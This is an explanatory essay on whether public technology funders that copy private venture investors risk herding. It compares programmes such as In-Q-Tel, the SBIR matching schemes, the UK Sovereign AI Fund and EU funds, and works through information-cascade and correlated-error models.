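# Herding risk when governments follow private investors in strategic technology

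## What does it mean for a public funder to follow private investors?

Governments around the world fund young technology companies. Officials must choose among firms with little revenue and products that may not work yet, and many officials decide partly by watching private investors. A ministry may fund a company only after a private investor has done so, buy shares in the same deal and at the same price as private investors, or give private investors seats on the committee that votes on funding.

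In each case the officials treat a private investor's visible decision to fund a company, and the price the investor pays, as evidence of the company's quality. This evidence is an *investor signal*. *Signal-following* is when a public funder lets such signals decide, wholly or partly, what it funds. It can instead rely on its *own information*, which is what it learned for itself before looking at what others did.

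### How venture capital works

The investors whom governments watch are mostly venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies that might grow very fast. Bank loans suit such companies badly because interest is due from the start, and a company still developing its product has no steady income to pay it from. Unlike a shareholder, a bank also earns nothing extra if the company becomes enormous.

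A venture capital firm usually sets up each of its funds as a limited partnership, according to Berger, Criscuolo and Dechezleprêtre's OECD primer *Understanding Government Venture Capital* (2025). The *general partners* run the fund and pick the companies, in return for a management fee and a share of the profits. The *limited partners*, typically pension funds and insurers, supply the capital and have little say in how it is used. A fund lasts 7 to 12 years, and in that time the general partners must find companies, help them grow, sell the stakes and hand back the proceeds. The sale is called the *exit*, and it happens when either a larger company buys the firm or the firm's shares go on the stock market.

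Companies raise the money in rounds. The OECD's *Leveraging venture capital for SMEs* gives typical sizes of $1–4 million for a seed round, within about two years of founding, $15–40 million for a Series B and $40–100 million for a Series C, with a Series A between seed and B. Paying in stages lets investors stop funding a company that is doing badly. Each round also sets a price for the company. If investors pay $5 million for new shares that make up 20% of the company, they have valued all of it at $25 million. That valuation is negotiated by a handful of people rather than set in a market with thousands of traders. Usually one of them, the lead investor, settles the terms and does most of the checking, and the others join on those terms. Even a round with eight investors may therefore depend largely on one firm's checks.

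Before investing, private investors carry out *due diligence*, which means checking a company's technology, finances, people and market. They ask whether the product works, whether a rival could copy it, whether the accounts and contracts match the founders' claims, and whether enough customers would pay. Some of the answers can be expressed as numbers, but much of the rest is what economists call soft information, such as an impression of how a founder takes criticism. In *The Dance Between Government and Private Investors*, Bai, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) argue that officials may find decisions based on such information hard to duplicate. Outsiders seldom see any of these findings. The investor signal they receive is that a funding round closed, and sometimes at what valuation, without the investors' reasons.

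### What governments mean by strategic technology

"Strategic" is a political label, and governments define it differently. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) limits its list to advanced technologies that "are or may become critically important to U.S. national security". The list has 15 areas, including artificial intelligence and autonomy, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*. Australia's definition is wider, covering technologies that could enhance or endanger the national interest, including prosperity and social cohesion. *List of Technologies*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, recommends this definition to other countries. The Government of Canada's *Sensitive Technology List* has 11 areas, including energy, life science and quantum technology.

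All of these lists assume that the country has a stake in the technology beyond its owner's profit. Economists call such a stake an *externality*, a benefit or harm to people outside the deal that the investor is not paid or charged for. For example, a domestic supplier of a vital component may keep other factories running in a crisis, but its shareholders receive nothing for that service. So in strategic technology, an investor's estimate of profit can easily differ from a government's estimate of value.

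Governments have moved into strategic technology largely alongside private investors. The OECD reports that public venture programmes have recently turned towards green technology, defence and "deep tech", meaning companies built on new science or engineering. It cites an estimate that deep-tech companies take 25–40% longer between funding stages than other technology firms, which makes them an awkward fit for a fund that must sell all its holdings within 7 to 12 years.

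### The case for following

The main argument for following private investors is that picking young companies is difficult, and people who do it for a living ought to be better at it than people who do it occasionally. They also have more reason to try. In *The government as an (effective) venture capitalist* (2021), Bai, Bernstein and colleagues point out that private financiers' pay depends heavily on how their investments turn out, which is true of almost no government employee. Private investors also save money for the next project when they shut down a failing one, whereas an official who does so has to explain a public loss.

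Public investment is also open to favouritism. Bai and colleagues allow in their analysis for officials who press companies to hire relatives or take up politicians' "pet projects". Berger and colleagues point to elections, which may lead a minister to prefer something to announce this year over a company that will matter in ten years. A private partner with money at risk has a reason to object to both. That is why some public funds let their managers invest only alongside a private partner. The condition narrows their choice of companies, but it should also keep public money out of weak businesses that no investor would back with their own money.

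The argument from skill is weaker than it looks, because it depends on who works at the public fund. Berger and colleagues write that the literature commonly assumes generalist officials pick the start-ups, and that this assumption is often wrong. Many public funds hire investment professionals, and Germany's High-Tech Gründerfonds gives its managers a share of the profits. They also describe a Swedish study in which researchers watched a government fund's managers decide on 125 proposals and found that they used much the same criteria as private funds. Using similar criteria doesn't show that the managers chose as well, but it is evidence against the idea that officials cannot do the job at all. This objection doesn't affect the argument from favouritism, because even a skilled manager can come under political pressure.

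Following private investors has a more basic limit, however good the investors are. Their due diligence is meant to establish whether a stake will sell at a profit before the fund closes, while the government needs to know whether the country will be better off and whether the company needed public money in the first place. A private investor's decision is good evidence about likely profit but only indirect evidence about the government's concerns.

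### A scale of reliance

Public funders differ in how much they depend on investor signals. One simple way to compare them is by what happens when private investors decline to invest.

| Arrangement | If private investors decline | What the public funder still judges |
|---|---|---|
| Matching requirement | No public money | Whether to refuse a company that has found its match |
| Joining a private round on its terms | There is no round to join | Which rounds to join, but not the price |
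| Private members on the investment committee | Funding depends on the votes | The whole case, with private investors in the room |
| Investor signals as one piece of evidence | The funder can still pay | The whole case |
| Choosing first and alone | Nothing changes | The whole case, without a signal to lean on |

A *matching requirement* is a rule that the government pays only if the applicant also raises a set amount from other sources. It gives private investors a veto over public funding. In some programmes, officials examine every company that has a match and reject some, so their own information still affects which companies get funded. In others, a match is enough, so private investors can also commit public money. For example, private individuals make the investment decisions in the European Angels Fund, and the fund matches their money on equal terms, as Berger and colleagues describe.

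The second row is a form of *co-investment*, in which public and private money enter the same company or fund together. Here the government follows the private investors' decision to invest and also accepts their valuation, whereas an agency that pays a matched grant doesn't have to judge what the shares are worth.

The table leaves out governments that become limited partners in private funds, where they choose a manager and the manager chooses the companies. The OECD reports that this indirect route has grown more prominent over the past decade. It also describes cases where a public bank commits money first and its commitment draws in pension funds that would otherwise have stayed out. Because either side can move first, the list of investors in a joint deal does not show who followed whom.

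### How large the practice is

Bai and colleagues made the widest count of national programmes that finance new companies, directly or through intermediaries, by searching 190 directories and reports. The March 2023 version of their paper covers 755 programmes in 66 countries, all active at some point between 1995 and 2019. The government required matching private capital in 43% of them, private investors sat on the investment committee in 35%, and the government channelled its money through intermediaries in 7%. A programme can fall into more than one of these groups.

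From 2010 to 2019, the programmes had a combined budget averaging $156 billion a year, while traditional venture funds invested $153 billion a year. This comparison slightly overstates the public side, because the public total includes loans and tax credits, many of which go to bigger and older companies. Without the programmes built mainly on debt, the public figure still exceeds $90 billion a year, according to the December 2022 version of the paper by Bai and colleagues.

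The comparison has probably shifted since the period these figures cover. The OECD puts combined private and public venture investment at $669 billion in 2021 alone, before a steep fall over the next two years. The percentages are also shares of programmes, not of money, so a small grant scheme counts as much as a national investment bank. They exclude the European Union's own programmes and those of states, provinces and cities, because systematic data on the local ones are hard to get.

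Other sources suggest that governments rely on private investors even more when they buy shares. The OECD finds that private investors almost always match government venture investments, and gives this as one reason public portfolios tend to mirror market trends. In Europe, governments took part in 42.2% of venture investments, either directly or through private funds, according to *Direct and Indirect Government Venture Capital Investments in Europe* (2018). None of these numbers measures *additionality*, which is how much happens that would not have happened without public money. Governments often do not check this. Berger and colleagues cite OECD data in which only 11% of public equity schemes for entrepreneurs had been evaluated.

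### Herding and honest agreement

*Herding* means making the same choice as others because they made it, rather than because of one's own information. A public agency and a venture fund can back the same company without herding, since they may simply both be right. In principle, the agency did not herd if it would have chosen the same company without knowing of the fund's decision.

The distinction matters because a second funder's approval adds information only if it was reached independently. Suppose that half of all applicants are good companies, and that each of two funders judges any applicant correctly 70% of the time. One approval raises the chance that the company is good from 50% to 70%. A second, independent approval raises it to about 84%. If the second funder copied the first, the chance stays at 70%, even though an outsider still sees two approvals.

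In practice, public and private funders can make the same choices without one copying the other. Both may have read the same published trial result, in which case their judgements are not independent even though neither followed the other. They may also share a goal. Bai and colleagues note that officials whose programmes depend on success stories, or on the proceeds of past exits, feel pressure to chase the companies with the best financial prospects, just as investors do. A matching requirement also aligns public choices with private ones, because officials must turn down any company without a private backer, even one they believe in. And the private investors may already be copying one another. The OECD says that venture funds "operate by mimicry", looking for the kinds of company that paid off before.

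### What could go wrong

Critics of signal-following have several different failures in mind, and a programme can suffer from one without the others.

One is *correlated errors*, mistakes that several funders make together because they rely on the same evidence or on each other. In the example above, two independent funders would both approve a bad company only 9% of the time. If one copies the other, that figure is 30%. The same applies to whole sectors. According to the OECD, AI companies were receiving more than half of all venture investment by the second half of 2025. A government that matched private money in every sector would have concentrated its own money in AI at the same time.

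A public funder can pick sound companies and still overpay for them, particularly if it accepts whatever valuation the lead investor agreed to. Its money also adds to demand for shares in a limited number of companies, which may raise their next valuations. A funder that treats a high price as a sign of quality will then find those companies more attractive.

The remaining worry is neglect. Even if private investors never made a mistake or overpaid, they would have no financial reason to fund work that benefits the public but earns them nothing. A clear example is *safety work without a market*, meaning research that lowers risks from AI but yields nothing its funder can sell. Investors who turn this work down are right by their own standard, so more careful due diligence would not change their decision, and a public funder that waits for a private match will wait indefinitely.

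## How do the main programmes use investor signals?

Programmes that say they work with private investors can give those investors very different amounts of power. It helps to compare who picks the company, who sets the price, whose due diligence the government relies on, and what could make the government turn down a company that private investors want to back. The last point matters most, because a government that would never turn down such a company has left the decision to those investors.

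### In-Q-Tel

In the late 1990s, officials at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) worried that commercial software was improving faster than the systems their usual contractors built. Many of the start-ups writing that software had little interest in the slow and secretive process of selling to the agency. So in 1999 the CIA backed the creation of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that is legally independent but funded mainly by the government. It buys small stakes in young companies whose products intelligence agencies could use.

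CIA officials give In-Q-Tel a list of technical problems, and its staff look for companies that might solve them. In-Q-Tel doesn't invest in a company that solves none of these problems, however many private investors want it. An investment usually comes with a *work programme*, a contract to adapt the product for intelligence users, for example so that it runs on a network cut off from the internet. To write this contract, In-Q-Tel's staff have to understand the product in some detail, so they can't rely only on what other investors found.

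In-Q-Tel has less influence on price. It typically supplies a small part of a round in which private investors put up most of the money, so it largely accepts a valuation that others negotiated.

It is harder to tell whether In-Q-Tel follows those investors or leads them. In-Q-Tel has long advertised that, by its own count, well over ten dollars of private money accompany each dollar it invests. But if it puts $1 million into a $16 million round, the ratio is 15 to 1 whether it persuaded the others to join or was the last to sign. Individual cases are more informative. In-Q-Tel led in the case of Palantir, a data-analysis company that struggled to interest venture capital firms in the mid-2000s. It backed Palantir early and introduced it to intelligence analysts who could try the product. One famous success doesn't show that In-Q-Tel usually leads, though its list of needs at least gives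 it a reason to look where other investors don't.

The main criticism of In-Q-Tel concerns its trustees, many of whom come from the technology and investment industries. In 2016 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that nearly half of them had some financial connection to a company In-Q-Tel had funded. Such ties are hard to avoid if the government wants trustees who know the market, and a connection doesn't prove that a trustee influenced a deal. But if a trustee's firm already holds shares in a company, In-Q-Tel's decision to invest is not clearly independent of that firm's, which makes its approval less useful as a second opinion.

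### The ordinary small-business awards

The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) is much larger and, in its ordinary form, gives investors no role in choosing companies. US agencies with large research budgets must reserve 3.2% of what they spend on outside research for SBIR and another 0.45% for a sister programme, STTR, in which a university or other non-profit institution does part of the work. Together the two pay out about $4–6 billion a year, according to *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization* (Zhang, 2026). Applicants must be American-owned businesses with no more than 500 employees, according to *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act Will Bring Big Changes* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin.

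In Phase I of the programme, a company tests whether its idea is feasible, and in Phase II it builds a prototype. In Phase III it sells the result to the government or other customers, without further SBIR money. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, runs the largest share of the programme, at about $3.1 billion a year across SBIR and STTR, according to Autonomy Global's *Show Me The Quan!* (2026). The National Academies found in interviews with programme managers that technical experts in each military service choose the research topics. Companies then compete to work on them. The department pays for research under a contract and receives no shares, so nobody has to value the company.

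In these phases an agency chooses without an investor signal, and its award can serve as a signal to private investors. After Phase II, a company may have a working prototype but no factory, no military buyer with money in this year's budget, and no investor willing to wait for a buyer. Officials call this gap the "valley of death", and most of the newer SBIR schemes are meant to bridge it with matched money.

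### The Air Force's matches

The Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, runs two such schemes through AFWERX, its innovation arm. TACFI (Tactical Funding Increase) provides $375,000 to $2 million of SBIR money, and STRATFI (Strategic Funding Increase) provides $3 million to $15 million. Both are open only to companies with current or recent Phase II work.

AFWERX lists two matching options for each scheme in *Frequently Asked Questions PY26 STRATFI/TACFI Program*. For TACFI, the company needs one dollar for each SBIR dollar, either from a government budget outside SBIR and STTR or from a private source. For STRATFI, a company seeking $5 million of SBIR money needs either $10 million from other government budgets, or $5 million from those budgets and $10 million from private investors.

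STRATFI and TACFI require matching funds, but private investors do not have a veto. A company with no private backer can still qualify if officials outside the SBIR programme provide enough money. Private money can cover the whole match for TACFI, but STRATFI requires some government money even when a company has private investors.

Private investment alone isn't enough for a company to be selected. A government official has to submit the application. The company also needs a military organisation to agree to be the *end-user*, which will benefit from the technology, and one to act as the *customer*, which will buy it. The same organisation may fill both roles. For STRATFI, the head or deputy head of a high-level organisation, such as a major command, must sign for the customer. AFWERX makes the final choice after several levels of review. The government can therefore reject a company that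 is popular with investors because no military organisation wants its product, or because AFWERX's reviewers prefer another applicant.

AFWERX selected 115 companies in programme year 2025, 27 for STRATFI and 88 for TACFI, according to its *Strategic & Tactical Funding Increase Program*. It lists $499 million of SBIR money, $556 million of matching government money, and "$768" of matching private money, which presumably means $768 million. If so, private investors supplied about $1.54 for each SBIR dollar, but only 73 cents for each public dollar once the matching government money is included. A programme can therefore appear roughly twice as successful at attracting private money if it leaves out the matching government money.

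#### What counts as private money

The Air Force is unusually open about why it wants a private match. AFWERX's *Tactical Funding Increase (TACFI) Program Matching Funds Guidance* (2026) states that the aim is "outside validation of the company's technology commercialization potential". The detailed rules are mostly meant to make that validation hard to fake.

Owners, their relatives and affiliated businesses cannot provide the match, and two small companies cannot qualify each other by swapping investments. The money must be cash, which officials regard as stronger evidence of interest than free equipment or staff time. An ordinary loan doesn't count, because a lender only has to believe that the company will repay it, whereas a shareholder has to believe that the technology will sell. Money that goes straight back to the investor doesn't count either. If a large company invests $750,000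 and then takes on $250,000 of paid work as the small company's subcontractor, only $500,000 counts.

The definition of a private source is looser. It includes universities, non-profits and customers who pay in advance for a new product, as well as venture capital firms. Even money from a foreign government can count as third-party money, subject to approval. An advance order suggests that the buyer wants to use the product, while an equity investment suggests that the investor expects to sell the shares for more. Officials add these payments together to reach a ratio, so the ratio does not distinguish between the two kinds of evidence.

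TACFI's timing rules create a further problem, because a company can count outside money it received up to 24 months before applying, as long as the money arrived after its Phase II work began. An investment made two years ago reflects what the investor knew then about the company, its technology and its rivals. The Air Force also can't have caused an investment that the company had already received. Such an investment may be reasonable evidence of quality, but it is poor evidence of additionality, since a company that has already raised what it needed may not need government money.

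STRATFI's rules also let investors wait to see whether the government commits, because an outside investment can qualify even if it arrives in the first month of the STRATFI work. In August 2026 the Space Force's part of the scheme selected 11 companies for a package of $562.5 million, including $245 million from private investors, according to Space Systems Command's *SpaceWERX Selects 11 Companies to Power the Next Generation of Space Capabilities* (2026). Officials encourage investors to follow the government. Arthur Grijalva, who directs the Space Force's innovation arm, called STRATFI a tool to "signal demand to industry and private investors".

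Both uses make sense separately. The Air Force can learn from investors about commercial prospects, and investors can learn from the Air Force about military demand. The uses conflict when the same deal serves both. If an investor joins mainly because the Air Force is about to pay, the Air Force learns little from the investment that it did not already believe.

### Strategic Breakthrough Awards

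*Public Law 119–83* (2026), signed on April 13, let other agencies make large matched awards. It revived SBIR and STTR after a lapse of about six months and created Strategic Breakthrough Awards of up to $30 million for projects of up to 48 months. To qualify, a company must already have won a Phase II award, use market research to show that its technology is an effective solution, and find matching funds at least equal to the award.

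Only agencies that must spend more than $100 million a year on SBIR can make these awards. They can spend up to 0.5% of their outside research budget on them, taken from their SBIR money, according to the bill text in the Congressional Record (2026). Since SBIR's total share of that budget is 3.2%, an agency could move almost a sixth of its SBIR programme into the new awards.

Under the statute, the match can come from new private capital, new government money from outside Phases I and II of SBIR and STTR, or any mixture of the two. For defence awards, at least 20% of the match must come from the Department of Defense, again from outside those phases. The blog of Granted AI, a company in the grants business, wrongly presents the award as available only to firms that can attract private capital. It also wrongly describes a 20% "non-defense" match for defence awards, which would require military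 suppliers to prove civilian demand for their products.

For a $10 million defence award, the company needs $10 million in matching funds, of which at least $2 million must be defence money and up to $8 million can come from private investors. The Air Force applies the same ceiling, as AFWERX tells applicants that private funds cannot exceed 80% of the match. At other agencies, a company could raise anywhere from none to all of the match privately.

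Sources also differ on the maximum award. According to Autonomy Global, Regina Sims, who directs the defence SBIR office, said in a 2026 briefing that SBIR money could provide at most $15 million of a contract worth up to $30 million. The statute, however, allows an agency to award up to $30 million of its Strategic Breakthrough money, before any match. The department appears to count the match towards the limit, which would be stricter than Congress required.

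The defence conditions give the military a firm veto. A senior acquisition official must commit to including the technology in a *program objective memorandum*, the document in which a service plans its spending for the coming years. The technology must also meet a high-priority military need. One AFWERX notice further limits applications to government officials who want to continue earlier SBIR work on low-cost hypersonic missiles. Erin Neal, who works with defence SBIR companies, told Zhang that such missiles have no consumer market. Investor signals are a weak guide to products like these, because the size of the market depends on what one government decides to buy.

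Congress also set a different timing rule from the Air Force. Private matching capital must be new and must come "as a result of" the award, so money that a company raised two years ago should not qualify. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) advises clients that the funds must be newly obtained in connection with the award. This rule is better for additionality, at least on paper, although an investor who meant to invest anyway could present the money as a response to the award. But it makes the match weaker evidence of quality, because an investor whose commitment depends on the award is partly betting on the government's decision. An official who treats that commitment as independent proof of quality would be counting the same judgement twice.

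Another provision lets agencies treat a lack of investors as a reason to fund a company. When choosing companies, they can consider whether a technology area "is undercapitalized by private investment". This works only because other government money can supply the match, since a company in a field that investors avoid would otherwise fail the matching test. The criterion may also have little force, because Congress joined the four criteria with "or", which seems to let an agency consider some of the others instead.

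#### Matching a customer's money

The Department of War also runs a programme without private investors, called Accelerated Research for Transition (ART). It matches each dollar from a sponsor inside the department with one dollar of SBIR or STTR money, but it will not match money from the department's large contractors, according to the department's *ART Program Overview*. The sponsor must show strong demand for the technology and commit to putting it into use. Inside Government Contracts' *SBIR/STTR Is Back and the Department of War Is Wasting No Time* (2026) suggests that ART complements the Strategic Breakthrough Awards and may become one way of running them.

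A sponsor's money is also evidence, and it is closer to the government's concern because it shows that part of the military wants the technology enough to give up something else in its budget. A sponsor can still be wrong, and it may prefer improving its existing equipment to replacing it. But it won't necessarily make the same mistakes as venture capital firms, which is useful if the department wants to avoid correlated errors.

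Every SBIR and STTR applicant also faces a security check, whoever supplies the match. Under the 2026 law, officials must examine a company's cybersecurity, patents, employees and foreign ties, and must refuse a company whose links to anyone on any of eight federal watch lists pose a security risk. The law's term for this is "due diligence", although the check covers only a small part of what a private investor would examine. An agency could therefore check security thoroughly itself while relying on an investor's judgement about whether the business will survive.

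### The UK Sovereign AI Fund

Sovereign technology funds buy shares, so unlike SBIR they have to consider what a company is worth. The British government's Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million and invests from the earliest rounds through to the growth stage. On its website, the fund promises "Market terms. Market speed", and in *Backing British AI Startups* it tells founders that any serious venture capital firm can write a cheque and that "We match their terms". The site lists cheques of £1–10 million, although the page's description for search engines gives an upper limit of £20 million.

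Taken literally, a promise to match private terms means that private investors set the price. The promise makes sense because a state that demanded a lower price would lose the best companies to other investors, and one that offered a higher price would give taxpayers' money to the founders. But the promise also means that when private investors overpay, the fund does too.

The fund's investment staff decide which deals to join, unlike Britain's pandemic-era Future Fund, which matched private investment in any company that met its conditions. The fund lists five priority areas: computing infrastructure, foundation models, health and life sciences, scientific discovery, and AI trust and safety. It can therefore refuse a company that investors like if the company is outside these areas or would do little for Britain. But these are broad aims, and almost any promising British AI company could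 claim to meet one of them.

Two deals from November 2026 show how this works. On November 11 the fund and the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, joined a Series C round in Fractile, a chip designer based in London and Bristol. The round was worth more than £500 million and valued the company at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Other investors included CapitalG, Lightspeed and Redpoint. On November 23 the fund joined a Series A round in Agon, which builds simulated battlefields for training and testing military AI. The round was worth $70 million and valued the company at $450 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). The National Security Strategic Investment Fund, another government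 fund, also took part, as did private investors including Northzone, Lakestar and Lux Capital.

In both cases the government's headline figures cover the whole round without separating out the public investment, which makes the state's role difficult to judge. The Fractile round was larger than the entire £500 million fund. If the fund kept to the higher of its two published limits, £20 million, it supplied less than 4% of the money and bought less than 0.4% of the company. An investor that small would have had little influence on the price. In Agon's much smaller round, an investment near the limit could have been a substantial share of the money and given the fund a real say in the terms.

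Both rounds were also unusually large for their stage. Fractile raised at least five times the top of the OECD's typical range for a Series C, and Agon's Series A was larger than the OECD's range for a Series B. Companies like these have already attracted plenty of private interest, so public money has to be justified by something private investors were not providing, such as a British shareholder that cares where the company builds its products.

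Investments by two public funds in the same round count as two separate endorsements only if each fund decided independently. Tristam Constant, Agon's chief executive, called the two funds' joint investment "a strong endorsement of our mission". The Cabinet Office's published account of the deal does not make clear whether they decided independently, or how much technical checking they did for themselves.

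The fund's other offers depend much less on investors. It can give a start-up as many as a million hours on government-funded AI chips, fast-track visas for staff, access to national datasets, and awards or contracts of up to £10 million. The government can decide on any of these without a valuation, by asking what the company would do with them. At the Budget in late October 2026, the government promised the fund another £140 million and a new focus area in physical and industrial AI.

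### The European Union's funds

The European Innovation Council (EIC) is the EU's main direct funder of young deep-tech companies. Its Accelerator programme combines grants with equity investments. Outside experts first assess written applications, and the best applicants then face a jury that includes investors and entrepreneurs. The jury gives people from the private market a large say in who wins, but they judge for the EIC and do not have to invest their own money. A company can pass the jury before any private investor has backed it.

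Investor signals become more important when the EIC buys shares. The EIC Fund, which holds the shares, carries out its own due diligence and usually looks for private investors to join the round. For its largest investments, of €10–30 million under the STEP Scale Up scheme, a company must already have a commitment from a qualified investor to provide at least 20% of the round. The EIC therefore relies on private investors least for small, early grants and most for large, late investments. This is partly sensible, because older companies have more of a record for investors to examine, but it also gives private investors the most influence over the largest public investments.

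The Scaleup Europe Fund goes further by having a private manager pick the companies, check them and negotiate the price. The European Commission planned it as a multibillion-euro fund for companies that have outgrown the EIC, combining EU money with money from pension funds, foundations and other large investors. The Commission can influence the fund's rules and the choice of manager, but once the fund is running, officials would have little power to refuse a company that fits the rules.

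A proposed €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund would be far larger than either. At that size, the choice between an EIC-style selection process and a private manager would determine whether public officials or private investors directed a large part of Europe's technology funding.

The table compares the programmes on the four questions. "Price" means the valuation of the company, so it does not apply where the government funds research without receiving shares.

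| Programme | Who picks the company | Who sets the price | Whose due diligence counts | What could make the state say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Q-Tel | Its staff, from the CIA's list of needs | Mostly private investors | Its own on technology and fit, with private investors' on the business | No intelligence use |
| SBIR Phases I and II | Agency officials | No shares, so no price | The agency's | A weak proposal or a security risk |
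| TACFI and STRATFI | AFWERX, after a military application | No shares, so no price | The military's on need, and outside funders' on commercial potential if the match is private | No end-user or customer, or a better applicant |
| Strategic Breakthrough Awards (defence) | The department | No shares, so no price | The department's on need and security, with private investors' as a supplement | No defence money or no planned purchase |
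| UK Sovereign AI Fund | Its staff | Private investors, if the fund matches their terms | Split between fund and investors not public | Outside its priorities or little benefit to Britain |
| EIC Accelerator | Outside experts and a jury | Negotiated, usually with private investors | The EIC Fund's own, with private investors' in joint rounds | The jury's rejection or a problem the EIC Fund finds |
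| Scaleup Europe Fund | A private manager | The manager and other investors | The manager's | Only a breach of the fund's rules |

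## When does copying an informed investor spread mistakes?

Many public programmes act after private investors have decided. Late decisions are often not the best ones, even though the people making them can learn from everyone who decided earlier. Two papers from 1992 showed why this happens even if everyone involved is rational and honest.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. General opinion puts the chance that A is better at 51%. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person works out that the first had a tip for A, which cancels her own tip for B. That leaves the 51% chance, so she goes to A as well. The third person learns nothing from her choice, because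 she would have gone to A whatever her tip was, so he is in the same position she was, and so is everyone after him. All 100 people end up in A, although their tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

The second person chose sensibly for herself, but if she had followed her own tip, the third person and everyone after would have chosen B. Banerjee calls the harm her choice did to the others a "herd externality".

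### How an information cascade goes wrong

An *information cascade* is a sequence of decisions in which each newcomer rationally ignores its own information and copies those before it. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculated how often cascades lead to the wrong decision. To apply their model to investors, suppose that half of all companies are good and that investors decide one after another whether to back the same company. Each investor's own information is right 70% of the time, independently of the others'. Investors see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them, and toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

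Suppose the company is good. The first investor gets favourable information 70% of the time and invests. The second then invests if her own information is also favourable (70%), or if it is unfavourable and the coin tells her to invest (half of 30%, or 15%). The first two decisions therefore come out as follows:

- Both invest: 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5%.
- Both decline: 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5%.
- One invests and one declines: the remaining 21%.

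If the first two investors both invest, the third should too, even if her own information is unfavourable. The first investor must have had favourable information, which cancels hers, and the second probably did too, so the company still has about a 57% chance of being good. Because the third investor would invest regardless of her own information, the fourth learns nothing from her decision, and everyone afterwards invests too. By the same reasoning, if the first two decline, everyone after them declines. If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third investor is in the same position as the first.

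The process repeats, two investors at a time, until a pair agrees. The chance that the first pair to agree is wrong is 19.5 ÷ (19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%. For any accuracy p, the chance of ending in the correct cascade is p(p + 1) ÷ 2(1 − p + p²), which is about 75% when p is 0.7. The same error rate applies to bad companies, so investors end up funding about a quarter of bad companies and refusing about a quarter of good ones.

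If eleven investors judged the company separately and took a majority vote, at least six would have to be wrong for the vote to be wrong, which happens about 8% of the time. In the cascade, hundreds of investors are right 75% of the time, only slightly more often than the 70% for one investor alone. Together they have enough information to do much better, but most of it never affects a decision. Cascades also start quickly, and the chance that ten investors decide without starting one is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04%.

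*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews three decades of research on information cascades. Its 2021 version shows that a slightly better-informed first investor can make the outcome worse. Suppose she is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%. Instead of flipping a coin when his own information conflicts with her choice, the second investor copies her, as does everyone after. The group then settles on the wrong choice 29% of the time, compared with 25% when all investors are equally well informed. The others would benefit from such a leader only if she were right more than about 75% of the time. This is worrying for venture capital, where one lead investor often does most of the checking.

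A modest piece of public news, such as a failed product trial, can end a cascade, because the investors in it know that it rests on thin evidence. But the basic behaviour does occur in practice. The review cites field experiments at the Chicago Board of Trade in which financial professionals followed other people's wrong choices against their own information.

### Failing in company

Everyone in a cascade is trying to get the right answer, but managers may instead copy each other to protect their reputations, which economists call *reputational herding*. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models this with two managers who decide in turn whether to invest. Able managers receive useful information and the others receive noise, but no manager knows which kind he is. Employers judge the managers by their choices and the results.

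Scharfstein and Stein assume that able managers tend to make the same mistakes because they look at the same real evidence. Two managers who disagree therefore look less able, while two who agree and fail may just look unlucky. If the second manager doubts an investment that the first has made, investing too is safer for his career.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers can herd in this way even without shared mistakes. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of being good, and that investing in it earns £1 million if it is good and loses £2 million if it is bad. The first manager receives favourable information and invests. The second receives equally reliable unfavourable information, which cancels out the first manager's and returns the chance to 60%. Investing would lose his fund £200,000 on average. But the company is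 still more likely to succeed than to fail, so a manager who mainly wants to be seen making correct predictions will invest.

Public officials have similar incentives. An official who loses money on a company that five well-known venture firms also backed can tell auditors that the professionals made the same mistake, a defence that an official who invested alone would not have.

Experiments on delegation suggest that this kind of caution is common. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes a study in which participants either made a reservation or left it to someone else. They delegated more often when the reservation was for their boss than for themselves, and more often still when the boss would know who had made it. Officials also choose on other people's behalf while those people watch, though choosing a chip company is very different from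 making a reservation.

Co-investment makes it easier to avoid blame, because the official can point to the investor's due diligence and the investor can point to the government's approval. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that team members can free-ride on a shared reputation when they are jointly responsible, and that making one person responsible can solve the problem.

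Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001) note in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* that concern for reputation can also lead some managers to deviate from the rest. But better information may not stop the herding that it does cause. An official in a cascade would change her mind if she learned enough, but an official who fears blame may already know that the company is weak and fund it anyway.

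### How many opinions are ten investors worth?

Investors can make the same mistakes without copying anyone. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein show that speculators who plan to sell soon may all study the same information, even if it is unrelated to the asset's underlying value, because the resale price will depend on what other traders know. A venture firm that hopes for a higher valuation in the next round has a similar reason to study whatever the next investors will look at.

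A standard formula from statistics shows how much correlated errors reduce the value of extra opinions. Suppose that n investors each estimate what a company is worth, with equal accuracy, and that the errors of any two investors have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho). A ρ of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that they make identical errors. With independent errors, averaging the estimates divides the variance, a measure of the typical squared error, by n. With correlated errors, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n times that of a single estimate. The n estimates are therefore worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

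n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a ρ of 0.5, ten investors are worth 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, since even a hundred would be worth slightly less than two. With a ρ of 0.1, ten investors are worth about 5.3.

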